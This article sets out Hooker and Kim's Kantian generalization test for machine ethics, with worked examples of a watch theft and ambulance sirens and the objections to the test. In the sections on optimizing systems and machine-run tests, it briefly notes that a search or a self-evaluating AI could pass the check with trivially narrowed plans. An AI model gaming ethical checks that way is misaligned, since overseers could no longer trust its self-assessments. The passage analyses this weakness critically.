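# Generalization tests of an agent's actual reasons in deontological machine ethics

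## Background: judging an action by the reason for it

Machine ethics studies how to make computer systems act ethically. One branch, deontological machine ethics, draws on the philosophical tradition of judging conduct by rules and duties, commonly associated with Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Since 2018 John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University, later with Thomas Donaldson of the Wharton School, have developed a proposal within this branch for judging a machine's action together with the reasons for it. An action passes their test only if the agent can rationally believe that those reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way.

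An example adapted from *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) shows why an agent's reasons matter. On Monday an ambulance driver turns on the siren and lights because a patient needs to reach a hospital quickly. On Tuesday the driver does the same to get to an appointment with the boss. A rule that simply permits or forbids the siren treats both trips alike. Adding a condition, such as "only with a patient aboard", separates them. But suppose a patient is aboard and the boss is also waiting at the hospital. The act and its surroundings are then the same whether the driver is hurrying for the patient or for the meeting. The difference lies in what the driver would do on other days, since a driver who hurries for meetings would also use the siren in an empty ambulance. A test based only on the act and its surroundings cannot detect that difference.

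Kant holds in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that an act is not morally good merely because it conforms to the moral law. A person who does the right thing out of self-interest does it by luck, because they would have acted differently if their interests had been different. Kant was asking which acts deserve moral credit, whereas for Hooker and Kim, reasons also help determine whether an action is ethical at all. By "reasons" they mean the conditions that the agent takes as justifying the action, not its psychological causes. The full set of these conditions is the agent's rationale.

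### Maxims and the Formula of Universal Law

Kant calls the principle on which an agent acts a "maxim". A maxim specifies an act, a type of circumstance and an end, as in "I will use the siren when I am late, in order to arrive on time." It describes what one agent wills, wisely or not. Hooker and Kim instead use the term "action plan" for an action together with its reasons, written in the form "if conditions C hold, do A". The conditions include the agent's purpose, such as wanting a new watch in a plan to steal one. Hooker (2018) explains in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that "maxim" is unidiomatic in English and tends to bring in Kantian ideas that the theory does not need.

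Kant tested maxims with his Formula of Universal Law, which tells agents to act only on a maxim that they could also will to be a law for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* lays the test out in four steps:

1. State the maxim.
2. Recast it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances must act that way.
3. Ask whether acting on the maxim is even conceivable in a world with that law.
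4. If it is, ask whether a rational agent could will to act on it there.

The agent also has to imagine living in that world. The Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard notes that Kant describes a moral agent who asks what world he would create and then places himself in it.

The standard example is a lying promise. Someone who needs money promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. If everyone lied whenever lying got them what they wanted, and everyone knew this, nobody would take anyone's word. But the borrower's plan requires a lender who believes the promise. The imagined world would have to both contain and lack the practice of promising, so the maxim fails at step three. A maxim of never helping anyone fails at step four instead, because a world where people never help each other is conceivable, but Kant thought no rational agent could will it.

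Hooker and Kim's test comes closest to step three, though it focuses on what the agent can rationally believe would happen. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) trace their principle to Kant's formula but note that their formulation differs from his.

### The universality of reason

A premise that Hooker and his co-authors call the universality of reason explains why it matters what would happen if everyone lied, even though not everyone will. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) states the premise as the claim that rationality depends on one's reasons and not on who one is. Someone who lies because it is convenient takes convenience as a sufficient reason for lying. Nothing in that reason mentions the particular liar, so it must be sufficient for anybody. The liar has in effect adopted a policy for everyone, and under that policy nobody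 would believe convenient lies, so they would achieve nothing. Hooker adds that this is not a prediction, since other people may go on telling the truth. He claims only that the liar's reasons are incompatible with everyone acting on them. For this line of thought, he and Kim refer readers to Onora O'Neill's reconstruction of Kant in *Acting on Principle*, first published in 1975.

A critic can object to this argument that granting that a reason would justify anyone is different from choosing that everyone act on it. A liar can accept that other people in the same position have an equally good excuse, and count on them not to use it. Hooker responds by treating every choice of action for oneself as a choice for all agents, but that is close to what the critic doubts. Kim and colleagues do not try to settle the matter. They say they want to show that the deontological tradition suits the job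 of building ethics into machines, not to prove it superior.

### The description problem

Even someone who accepts the universality of reason has to know which principle to test, and the act alone does not determine that. O'Neill points out in *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2014), a chapter of her book, that indefinitely many descriptions are true of any act and any agent, so one act falls under many principles. Testing these principles can settle what to do only if they all pass or all fail. Otherwise, somebody must first say which description is relevant.

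A thief steals a watch from an open display. The theft fails the generalization test if it is described as "taking what I want from a shop when I can get away with it", because if everyone did this, the shop would lock up its watches and nobody would get away with it. But it is also accurate to describe the theft as "taking a watch at ten past four on a Tuesday in a yellow raincoat". If everyone acted on that description, almost nothing would change, and the shop might never notice. A self-interested agent who may choose the description can therefore make nearly any theft pass the test.

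The classic statement of the problem comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She wrote that Kant was too strict about lying to notice that a lie might have some other relevant description, such as "a lie in such-and-such circumstances", and concluded that his rule about maxims is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". She made the same criticism of the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who she said had not noticed that murder and theft could be described in other ways, or that almost any action can fall under several principles of utility. O'Neill argues that no theory that tests principles and claims to guide action can avoid the problem. Philosophers are still discussing it, and *Rethinking Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe* (2025) starts from the same observation that one action can be good under one description and evil under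 another.

O'Neill also notes that critics have often accused Kant's ethics of being both empty and rigid. She finds this combination hard to understand, since an ethics that prescribes nothing cannot be rigid. The description problem may partly explain why critics make both charges. The test is rigid if the theorist fixes coarse descriptions, so that a lie is just a lie, but it forbids almost nothing if agents may describe their acts as they please. Hooker and Kim try to avoid both problems by testing only the description on which the agent actually acted.

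### Optimizing systems

In an optimizing system, training or search has selected the system's behaviour because it scores well on some measure. A simple example is a route planner that compares thousands of routes and keeps the fastest. Another is a reinforcement learning program, which repeats actions that have led to a numerical reward.

Such systems make the description problem worse. A human thief has to think up the yellow raincoat and may be too embarrassed to use it, but an automated search has no such restraint. Suppose an engineer scores a delivery system on speed and blocks every action plan that fails a universalization test. The search will keep the fastest plan that passes. If adding a trivial condition is enough to make a plan pass, a wide enough search will find such a plan, even if nobody meant to cheat.

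People usually have a reason for what they do before anyone asks for it, but a trained system may not have one at all. Training rewards behaviour regardless of how it is described, so the system may carry no stated rationale, and observers may be able to write several that fit its record equally well. Kim and colleagues list a related difficulty among the known problems of machine learning, namely reward functions too crude to represent complex ethical norms.

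O'Neill encountered a version of this problem long before it came up for machines. As a graduate student at Harvard in the late 1960s, she joined a seminar on the mathematical theory of rational choice and at first found its neatness persuasive. After a few months she concluded that the theory assumed a complete list of "the options" open to an agent, and that any such list raises Anscombe's question about descriptions again.

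### From Anderson and Anderson to the present

The idea of running Kant's test on a computer predates Hooker and Kim's work. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) considered a machine that would sort possible actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency. He also recognized that this check might be vacuous, catching only maxims that obviously contradict themselves.

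Hooker and Kim were arguing against the approach of Michael Anderson of the University of Hartford and Susan Leigh Anderson of the University of Connecticut, whose project site, Machine Ethics, lists systems going back to 2004. The Andersons start from cases on which ethicists agree and have a program look for a principle that fits the verdicts. They explain in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, that they took the idea from John Rawls, who proposed generalizing from intuitions about particular cases, testing the result on further cases and repeating the process.

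In one of the Andersons' examples, a patient refuses to take a medicine on time, though doing so would bring a small benefit, and the system must decide whether to notify a supervisor. The Andersons score each option on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order. In Hooker and Kim's illustration, notifying gets (0, 1, −2) and not notifying gets (0, −1, 2). Ethicists supply the verdict, which in this case is "don't notify". The program induces a general principle from enough scored cases. Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision when it is less than fully autonomous and would lead to either some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

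Hooker and Kim object that this approach builds on intuition, which shifts with morally irrelevant cues and offers no guidance where ethicists disagree. Their 2018 evidence that professional ethicists do no better than lay people was indirect, as they admit in a footnote, because the survey they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their conduct and does not examine their intuitions. By 2021 Kim and colleagues could cite several studies of the judgments themselves. Hooker and Kim also object to the scoring. If a company could please ten thousand shareholders by sending one innocent manager to prison, the penalty for violating her autonomy would have to rise to −10,001 to protect her. This objection holds only if the score for benefit grows with the number of people who benefit. A more basic limitation for present purposes is that the three scores omit the agent's reason. A system that stays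 silent out of respect for the patient would get the same scores as one that stays silent to save its operator trouble.

The alternative developed over six years. Hooker and Kim presented the generalization principle, along with principles on autonomy and utility, at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2018. In October 2018, they and Donaldson restated the generalization principle in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, which contrasts machines that copy human values with machines whose conduct must conform to ethical principles. Hooker finished revising a paper on autonomous machines that December, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* followed in July 2019.

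The 2021 article gives the fullest version. Ethical theory yields a test proposition, the factual statement that must be true for a given action plan to pass, and observation or machine learning is then used to find out whether it is true. For the watch theft, the three suggest asking shop owners how they would respond if theft became widespread. Hooker returned to the scheme in October 2024 with a short position paper, *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, in Nerode and Liu's workshop proceedings, *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*. There he calls what is being assessed an "action-cum-rationale".

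### Reading the notation

Most of the papers by Hooker and his co-authors state the test in modal logic, the logic of what must be and what may be. Readers need only a few symbols to follow the test.

| Symbol | How to read it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ¬S | not S | The siren is not on |
| S ∧ T | S and T | The siren is on and the road is busy |
| S → T | if S, then T | If the siren is on, cars pull over |
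| C(a) | agent a meets condition C | Driver a is late |
| ∀x C(x) | every x meets condition C | Every driver is late |
| ∃x C(x) | at least one x meets condition C | Some driver is late |
| □S | necessarily S | Cars must pull over, whatever happens |
| ◇S | possibly S | Cars might pull over |

The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ let a formula refer to everyone or someone without naming individuals. The diamond can be defined using the box, because "possibly S" (◇S) means the same as "it is not necessary that not S" (¬□¬S). Logicians often explain the box and diamond using possible worlds, which are ways things could be. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) gives the standard definition, in which □S is true at a world when S is true at all the worlds that neighbour it.

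Deontic logic, the logic of duty, replaces modal logic's necessity operator, the box, with an operator O for "it is obligatory that". The other two moral categories follow from O. An act S is forbidden when leaving it undone is obligatory (O¬S), and permitted when leaving it undone is not obligatory (¬O¬S).

Hooker and Kim give the box and diamond their own meanings: □S means that rationality constrains the agent to believe S, and ◇S means that the agent can rationally believe S. They write P(S) for "S is physically possible", which can confuse readers used to seeing P for permission. The generalization test contains no operator for duty. Its formula concerns only what an agent can rationally believe about the world. The claim that an ethical action plan must satisfy the formula comes from the moral theory outside it.

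## The generalization test step by step

### What an action plan contains

Hooker and Kim write an action plan as C ⇒ A and require the agent to regard the conditions in C as jointly sufficient and individually necessary for the action A.

"Jointly sufficient" means that the agent has decided to act whenever all the conditions hold. Suppose a thief gives two reasons for taking a watch: he wants one, and he can get away with it. If he would hold back on learning that a shop assistant would be fired over the theft, his list is incomplete and should also include "nobody will be fired". "Individually necessary" means that the agent will not necessarily act if any one condition is missing. If the thief would steal whatever the colour of the shop's door, the colour is not part of his plan. The definition says "not necessarily" because the agent might do the same thing under another plan, such as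 taking a watch to settle a grudge against the owner.

Both requirements concern the agent's own view. The reasons may be bad ones, as long as they are reasons and not just psychological causes. Hooker and Kim illustrate the difference in a 2019 version of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, published in AI Magazine, with a driver who avoids a bridge where he once had a serious accident. If he reasons that crossing it would make him nervous, and that feeling nervous is unpleasant, he has a reason for taking another route, even if the bridge is safe. If he steers away without thinking about why, his memory of the accident is only a cause. They treat the output of a robot's neural network the same way, as a cause of the robot's behaviour but not a reason for it.

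### The dual standpoint

The distinction between reasons and causes rests on what Hooker and Kim call a "dual standpoint" theory of action. Physical causes produce all behaviour, including human decisions. Hooker and Kim cite experiments in which a brain scanner picks up changes a few seconds before a person decides to move a finger. If decisions work this way, free action cannot mean behaviour without physical causes. Defining action as behaviour caused by reasoning, an idea Hooker traces to David Hume, raises the same problem again, because reasoning also has physical causes.

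Hooker instead defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite is not an action, because only chemistry and biology explain it, and nobody can reasonably suppose that the mosquito thought it over. A hiccup is not an action either, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is, because the person may have reasoned that people often recommend it and that it is worth a try. Hooker finds an early form of this idea in Kant, who described the world of understanding as only a "standpoint" that reason has to take to think of itself as practical.

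The definition does not mention human beings, so a machine could satisfy it. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, the robot answers that its mechanic found rust in its joints and advised it to stay away from water. Hooker thinks that an owner who can routinely talk to the robot this way can rationally regard it as an agent, even if the owner knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

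Hooker and Kim build on this account to argue that an agent's reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and that ethical principles are necessary conditions for that coherence. So when someone violates an ethical principle, their reasons don't explain what they did, and it counts as mere behaviour rather than action. Hooker accepts the surprising result that all actions are ethical.

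That conclusion is hard to believe, because a detective would find that the watch thief's reasons explain the theft very well. They look incoherent only to somebody who already accepts the universality of reason. But the generalization test does not depend on this conclusion, since we can ask whether the thief's plan generalizes without denying that he acted.

### Reading the formula

Kim and colleagues state the test as a condition on a plan C(a) ⇒ A(a), where a is the agent:

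◇P( ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

In words, agent a can rationally believe that it is physically possible for everyone to have this action plan while a's reasons still apply and a takes the action. The 2021 article adds subscripts to some symbols, so that ◇ₐ refers to what agent a can rationally believe and ⇒ₓ to what person x regards as a justification.

The diamond makes the test lenient. A plan fails only if rationality requires agent a to deny that the plan would survive universal adoption. Agent a does not have to believe that it would survive, so a plan passes when the evidence is mixed. The verdict also depends on what the agent can know. Hooker made this explicit in his 2024 position paper in Nerode and Liu's proceedings, where the diamond means that a belief is rational "given available evidence".

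The part beginning with ∀x sets up the imagined world in which everyone has the plan. On its own, it rarely leads to a contradiction. For example, there could be a world where every customer would steal if they could get away with it, but every shop keeps its goods behind locked glass. Nobody can get away with stealing, so nobody steals, and there is no contradiction.

Adding C(a) produces the contradiction, because C(a) requires the agent's own reasons to hold in that same world. For example, a thief who counts on getting away with the theft needs a shop that has not locked up its goods.

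A(a) rules out plans whose reasons would still hold under generalization but whose action would become impossible. For example, a reckless thief wants a watch and does not care whether anyone catches him. If everyone who wanted a watch stole one, he would still want one, so C(a) would hold. But if the shop then moved its watches to a vault, he could not take one, and A(a) would fail.

### The watch theft

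Kim and colleagues define three statements for the theft:

- C₁(a): agent a would like to possess an item on display in a shop.
- C₂(a): agent a can get away with stealing the item.
- A₁(a): agent a will steal the item.

The thief's plan is C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ⇒ A₁(a). It refers to "an item" and not "a watch" because a plan must give the agent's reasons in their most general form, and this thief would take other things for the same reasons. Putting the plan into the formula gives:

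◇P( ∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a) )

We can check this by supposing that everyone who wants an item on display and can get away with stealing it does so. Hooker and Kim note that many customers who enter the shop would like a new watch and could get away with stealing one. The shop would respond by putting the watches under glass and installing a security system. The thief would still want a watch, so C₁(a) would be true, but he could no longer get away with stealing one, so C₂(a) would be false. Anyone who knows how shops work can see this, so the thief cannot rationally believe that all the parts of the formula could be true together, and the theft is therefore unethical.

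A lie can pass the same test if the reason for it is different. In Hooker and Kim's 2019 example, employees in an Amsterdam office building told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was, though the family was hiding in the building. They lied to avoid telling the police where the family was. If everyone with that reason lied, the police might stop believing such denials, but the denials still would not tell them where anyone was hiding. The employees would still achieve their purpose, unlike someone who lies because deceiving people is convenient.

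The formula supports the verdict on the watch theft only if P means something stricter than physical possibility. Shops could physically keep their watches on open display while everybody steals them, though this is very unlikely. If P means only physical possibility, the thief can therefore rationally believe that the whole combination is possible, and the theft passes the test.

Kim and colleagues read P this weakly elsewhere in the article. To illustrate their separate principle of respect for autonomy, they describe a driver who must brake hard for a pedestrian while another car follows closely behind. They approve the braking because the two cars might not collide, "even if this is improbable". The thief's plan would also pass the generalization test if P were read this weakly.

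Kim and colleagues' informal statement of the theft case is stronger than their formula, because it says that the thief cannot rationally believe he *would* get away with stealing if everyone stole. One repair would be to restrict P to worlds where people and shops react roughly as they are known to. Another would be to replace P with a conditional, so that the agent must be able to believe that the reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them. The paper does neither, so anyone who uses the formula has to supply the stronger reading.

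### The siren rule

Their second example concerns an ambulance. Its condition C₃(a) is that an ambulance under agent a's control can reach its destination sooner by using its siren and lights. The action A₂(a) is that a will direct the ambulance to use them. Agent a is the driver or, for a self-driving ambulance, the designer of the software. The plan C₃(a) ⇒ A₂(a) therefore covers every trip on which the siren would save time, whether or not there is an emergency. The formula becomes:

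◇P( ∀x(C₃(x) ⇒ A₂(x)) ∧ C₃(a) ∧ A₂(a) )

This is true if the agent can rationally believe that sirens would still save time even if all ambulances used them on every trip. Other drivers pull over because a siren usually means that somebody's life may be at risk. If ambulances also used their sirens on the way back to the garage, drivers would learn that there is often no emergency. If most of them then started to ignore sirens, using one would no longer save time, and C₃(a) would be false.

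In Hooker and Kim's 2018 ambulance case, where a driver uses the siren to get to an appointment, the plan fails because the city would crack down on the practice. In the 2021 case, the plan fails even without a crackdown, because the siren itself stops working. The 2021 case is therefore closer to Kant's lying promise, in which universal lying destroys the trust that the liar relies on.

Kim and colleagues are more cautious about the siren than about the theft. They say only that if observation shows that most drivers would ignore universally abused sirens, this is evidence against the plan. The caution is justified, because the result depends on numbers that have to be observed. If half the drivers ignored the siren, using it might save an ambulance one minute instead of four. The ambulance would still arrive sooner with the siren than without it, so C₃(a) would hold and the plan would pass,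 although patients in real emergencies would be worse off. The test checks only whether the agent's own reason survives. Harm to other people matters only if it undermines that reason, and Hooker and his co-authors leave other harms to their principles of autonomy and utility.

The 2019 preprint *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* gives an earlier version of the siren case that treats the agent and the ambulance separately. In it, the siren must keep speeding up every ambulance the agent directs, whereas the 2021 formula mentions only the agent. The earlier version suits a software designer better, since one rule may run in every ambulance in a city. The universal adoption that the test imagines is then partly real, and the fleet alone might be enough to teach local drivers to ignore sirens.

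### How the versions differ

Hooker and his co-authors have published the formula at least five times, with small changes in the wording around it.

| Version | Role of the formula | Meaning of C ⇒ A | Meaning of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and Kim, 2018 | A plan is generalizable *only if* it is true | The agent takes C as sufficient reason for A | Physically possible |
| *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | A plan is ethical *only if* it is true | The agent takes C as justifying A | Physically possible |
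| *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, 2019 | A plan is generalizable *if and only if* it is true | The agent regards C as justifying A | Physically possible |
| Kim and colleagues, 2021 | A plan is generalizable *if and only if* it is true | The agent regards C as justifying A | Physically possible |
| Hooker in Nerode and Liu, 2024 | Executing a rule is ethical *only if* it is true | The agent will perform A when C holds | Possible |

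Whether the formula says "only if" or "if and only if", a plan can satisfy it and still be unethical, because the plan must also satisfy the other principles. With "only if", satisfying the formula is necessary for a plan to be generalizable but may not be sufficient. With "if and only if", the formula is Kim and colleagues' definition of "generalizable". Hooker and Kim need the stronger wording in the 2018 paper, where they argue that an overly narrow version of the ambulance driver's plan would count as generalizable. That does not follow if the formula is only a necessary condition.

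The change in the arrow has more serious effects. In 2021, C(x) ⇒ A(x) means that person x regards the conditions as justifying the action. But people can regard a theft as justified and still be too timid to steal. If everyone were like this, everyone would have the plan, yet the shop would have no reason to lock anything up. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem when they explain the formula, because they say that everyone *steals* when the conditions apply. Hooker and Kim's sufficiency requirement also avoids it, because it means that the agent has decided to act whenever the conditions hold.

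The 2024 arrow means that the agent will perform the action, so A(a) follows from the universal rule together with C(a) and becomes redundant. However, the arrow no longer has anything to do with justification. For example, an ambulance operator might earn a bonus for getting heart attack patients to hospital quickly, and its ambulances might therefore always sound the siren for such patients. The rule "If the patient is having a heart attack, use the siren" would be true in the 2024 sense because it correctly describes what the ambulances will do, even though the operator's reason is the bonus.

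Hooker reintroduces reasons by assuming that C(x) gives the most general conditions under which the agent is to act, and calls C(x) the rationale. In 2021 the link to reasons was part of the arrow's meaning, but here it depends on someone having written the rule honestly and in full. This makes little difference for a machine that runs on handwritten rules, because those rules produce its behaviour. It matters much more when an observer has summarized a trained system's behaviour as a set of rules, because the summary can fit everything the system does and still miss its reason for doing it.

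The logic cannot settle disputes of this kind. Kim and colleagues say that they do not define a deductive system or a formal semantics, and that they only borrow notation to make their principles more precise. A semantics would specify when C(x) ⇒ A(x) is true, and a deductive system would specify which formulas follow from which others. Without them, a computer cannot calculate a verdict from the formula, and two careful readers can disagree about how to read the arrow or P. Even a complete proof system could show only that a certain belief is irrational, not that an action is wrong, because the formula contains no deontic operator.

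### Test propositions

A plan's test proposition is the formula with the plan's conditions and action in place of C and A. The long formulas above for the watch and the siren are both test propositions. Kim and colleagues think software could generate test propositions fairly easily, because the procedure is mostly substitution.

Test propositions give ethics and observation separate roles. Kim and colleagues worry about machines that learn ethics by watching people, because people often don't act as they ought to. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist and misogynistic remarks. In their scheme, surveys and machine learning serve only to help establish whether a test proposition is true.

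Their suggestions for gathering the evidence have changed. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* proposes a poll on whether a thief could get away with taking unguarded goods if everyone did so. The paper admits that popular opinion can be irrational and offers it only as a first approximation of rational belief. Their later proposal, to ask shop owners, would give better evidence, since the owners' reaction decides whether the thief could still get away with it. In Hooker's 2024 paper, a separate "metasystem" evaluates the test propositions offline with the help of machine learning, and the AI system itself contains only the rules for action. The metasystem could also check whether a set of test propositions is logically consistent.

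Local facts can reverse the test's verdict on a plan. In some places, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and drivers already on the road expect this and make room. The 2018 paper treats a plan to do the same as generalizable there because it is already general practice and traffic keeps moving. Where drivers don't expect this, the same plan can fail the test. To apply the test, a designer has to find out what local drivers consider acceptable, but does not have to agree with them.

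The division is less clean than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call the falsehood of the thief's test proposition "a fact about the world", but the diamond makes the proposition a statement about what the thief can rationally believe. A survey of shop owners is therefore relevant only if the thief knows the result or could have guessed it. This isn't a problem in the watch example, because everyone can guess the result. It is more of a problem for something like the siren rule, where a driver and a traffic researcher might rationally believe different things and so get different verdicts on the same plan.

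A machine learning system trained on data from real shops would also have to extrapolate far beyond that data, because nobody has ever observed a world in which everyone steals. The direction of the effect is enough to decide the watch theft case, but the siren rule also requires an estimate of the effect's size.

### Whether a machine could run the test

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, argues that the proposal requires more than machines can do now, and perhaps more than they ever could. A machine running the test would have to judge what it is rational to believe, which seems to require some conception of belief and rationality. It would also have to understand which conditions an agent takes as justifying an action, and imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same plan, which McDonald considers far beyond the pattern recognition that neural networks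 are good at.

This objection applies only to automating the test. In Hooker and Kim's 2018 paper, human programmers identify the action plans and apply the principles to them. By 2019 Hooker and Kim had conceded much of McDonald's point. They wrote that a truly autonomous ambulance would have to perform thought experiments and assess whether its own beliefs were rational, and they called building such abilities into a machine "an extremely daunting challenge".

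McDonald was writing in the spring of 2022, before chat-based language models came into wide use. By late 2026 these models can do all three things in ordinary cases. If a user asks what would happen if every ambulance sounded its siren whenever that saved time, a model can give a sensible account of how drivers would get used to the noise and stop pulling over. It can also suggest what evidence would support or undermine that forecast, and list the conditions that a typical shoplifter would regard as justifying a theft. The test needs correct judgments about particular plans, so it does not depend on whether these abilities amount to having a conception of rationality.

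It is harder to know when to trust those judgments. Nobody can observe a world in which everyone has the same plan, so errors in forecasts about it may go unnoticed. If a system evaluates its own plans, its training may also have favoured answers that let those plans pass. McDonald's point about understanding agents still applies in a different form, because a model that can list a shoplifter's typical reasons may still be unable to identify the reasons a particular agent acted on, which are the ones the test examines.

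### Whether permissibility depends on reasons

Some moral philosophers would reject the test even if a machine could run it perfectly. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon hold that an agent's reasons do not normally determine whether an act is permissible. They argue against the doctrine of double effect, the view that it can be permissible to cause a harm one merely foresees but wrong to cause the same harm intentionally.

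Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, compares tactical bombing in a war with a terrorist campaign that kills the same number of noncombatants. The two seem to differ morally in an important way, but he thinks the difference only appears to lie in what the bombers are trying to do. Anscombe treated the distinction between intending and foreseeing as crucial for evaluating acts. Cavanaugh, in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, reports Thomson's reply that the distinction matters for evaluating agents instead. Moschella describes a related argument from Uwe Steinhoff, who says the usual pairs of examples differ in more than intent. When Steinhoff keeps everything else the same, he finds no difference in what seems permissible.

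Scanlon also explains why people make the mistake. In *Intention and Permissibility*, he distinguishes between using a moral principle beforehand, to decide what to do, and using it afterwards, to assess how somebody decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise for selfish reasons. This is normally wrong because he had promised. His selfishness is a fault in how he decided, and it does not explain why the act was wrong. Scanlon allows some exceptions. For example, an agent's intentions can affect permissibility when they help to predict what the agent will do next.

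Two ambulance drivers each have a dying patient aboard, and each uses the siren. The first driver's plan is to use it whenever that is faster, which we can suppose fails the test. The second driver's plan is to use it when a patient urgently needs a hospital and the siren would help, which passes. Both drivers do the same thing, but on Hooker and Kim's view only the second acts ethically. Scanlon would say that both may use the siren and that the first merely has a bad way of deciding. Hooker and Kim's view also seems to imply that the first driver should turn the siren off, which would be terrible for the patient.

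A Kantian can answer that the test assesses the use of the siren together with the reason for it, which Hooker (2024) calls an "action-cum-rationale". A failed test therefore rules out acting *on that plan*. The first driver can switch to the second driver's plan immediately, since the patient in the back meets its condition. The advice to him is to use the siren because the patient needs it, and to leave it off when there is no such patient. He can follow this advice without examining his motives, because he only has to decide which facts are enough to justify the siren. That is an ordinary part of deciding what to do, so the test can guide his decision as well as grade it afterwards.

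This reply addresses the worry about the patient, but it does not show that the first driver's emergency run was wrong. The problem with "whenever it is faster" is that it also covers trips with no patient aboard. Thomson and Scanlon can agree that using the siren on those trips is impermissible and still see nothing wrong with the emergency run, so their objection still holds for single acts.

This objection has less force against rules for machines. A designer chooses a rule before any trip, and the question is whether installing it is permissible. A machine told to sound the siren whenever that is faster will do so on many trips with no patient, so Scanlon's exception for intentions that predict conduct applies. He and the Kantian could both reject the rule, for different reasons. They would still disagree about two systems that behave identically in every situation they ever encounter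 but act for different reasons. Hooker and Kim would have to say that one system might be acting ethically and the other not, while Thomson and Scanlon would say that the same actions are permissible for both.

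## Why reasons must be stated in their most general form

The verdict of the generalization test can change with the wording of the action plan. Hooker and Kim therefore restrict what counts as an action plan in the first place. A plan must be "maximal", which means that it is as general as it can be while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. Their rule compares two sets of conditions, C and C′, that lead to the same action A:

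If C ⇒ A is an action plan, and C′ → C but not C → C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan.

The single arrow is ordinary implication. If C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ is narrower, because it covers only some of the situations that C covers. For example, "I am late for work on a Tuesday" implies "I am late for work", but not the other way round. If someone speeds whenever they are late for work, then "If I am late for work on a Tuesday, speed" is not their action plan, even though it correctly predicts what they do on Tuesdays.

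### The late ambulance driver

Hooker and Kim explain the rule with the example of an ambulance driver who is stuck in heavy traffic and will be late for an appointment with the boss. There is no medical emergency, but the driver turns on the siren and lights. The obvious account of the driver's reasons includes the appointment, the traffic and the chance to get away with it.

Hooker and Kim doubt that this account is true. They imagine the same driver on another day, late to collect the children from day care because the engine was hard to start. If the driver has no particular reason to use the siren for the boss and not for the children, the true reasons must be more general. The day care trip changes both the destination and the cause of the delay, so it loosens two conditions.

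| | Narrow plan | General plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why the trip matters | I am late for an appointment with my boss | It is really important to be on time |
| Why the siren helps | Heavy traffic will make me late without it | I will be late without it |
| Risk | I can get away with using it | I can get away with using it |
| Result of the test | Passes | Fails |

To run the test on the general plan, let I(a) mean that it is really important for driver a to be on time, L(a) that a will be late without the siren, G(a) that a can get away with using it, and S(a) that a uses it. The plan fails because the driver cannot rationally believe that all of this is possible together:

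¬◇P( ∀x(I(x) ∧ L(x) ∧ G(x) ⇒ S(x)) ∧ I(a) ∧ L(a) ∧ G(a) ∧ S(a) )

If all ambulance drivers used their sirens whenever they were in a hurry to get somewhere important, the city would crack down and monitor them closely. The driver would still want to be on time, but G(a) would be false. Under the narrow plan, drivers would use the siren when they were late for their bosses in heavy traffic. This happens rarely, so the driver could rationally believe that the city would not react even if they all did it. If the narrow plan counted as the driver's action plan, misusing the ambulance would therefore be generalizable.

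Applying the rule to this example takes some interpretation. Being late because of traffic implies being late, but being late for the boss does not strictly imply that punctuality is really important, since some bosses don't mind. The implication depends on what this driver thinks about the boss, so a computer could not find it just by comparing the two sentences.

The verdict on the trip to the boss thus depends on whether the driver would also use the siren on a trip to day care, which may never take place. Two drivers could make the same trip to the boss in the same traffic and get different verdicts, because only one of them would use the siren for the children. Surveys of motorists or city officials cannot reveal this difference, so somebody has to find out what the driver would do before there is a proposition to test.

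### Deleting a condition and replacing it

The day care question can show that a condition is too specific even when it meets the requirement of individual necessity. To check necessity, we delete a condition and ask whether the agent would still be certain to act. Without the appointment with the boss, only the heavy traffic and the chance to get away with using the siren remain, and the driver does not use it every time those two conditions hold. The appointment therefore looks necessary. We have to replace it with something else, such as day care, to find out that it was only one instance of a broader reason.

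Some Kantians, including O'Neill and Barbara Herman, have also looked for an agent's maxim by deleting any detail without which the agent would still have acted. Berker (2007), in *The Particular and the General*, gives two counterexamples. In one, a customer steals a piece of fudge because it looks like his late uncle and he wants to show it to his father. He would not have stolen it otherwise, so the resemblance stays in the maxim. Because such a resemblance is rare, the maxim almost certainly passes the generalization test.

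Replacing a detail of the plan works better here than deleting it, at least for some thieves. If the customer would also have taken a biscuit that looked like his grandmother, or anything else his father might enjoy, his plan is much broader, and a shop would have to respond if everyone adopted it. If he would have taken nothing but the fudge, his narrow plan is already as general as it can be.

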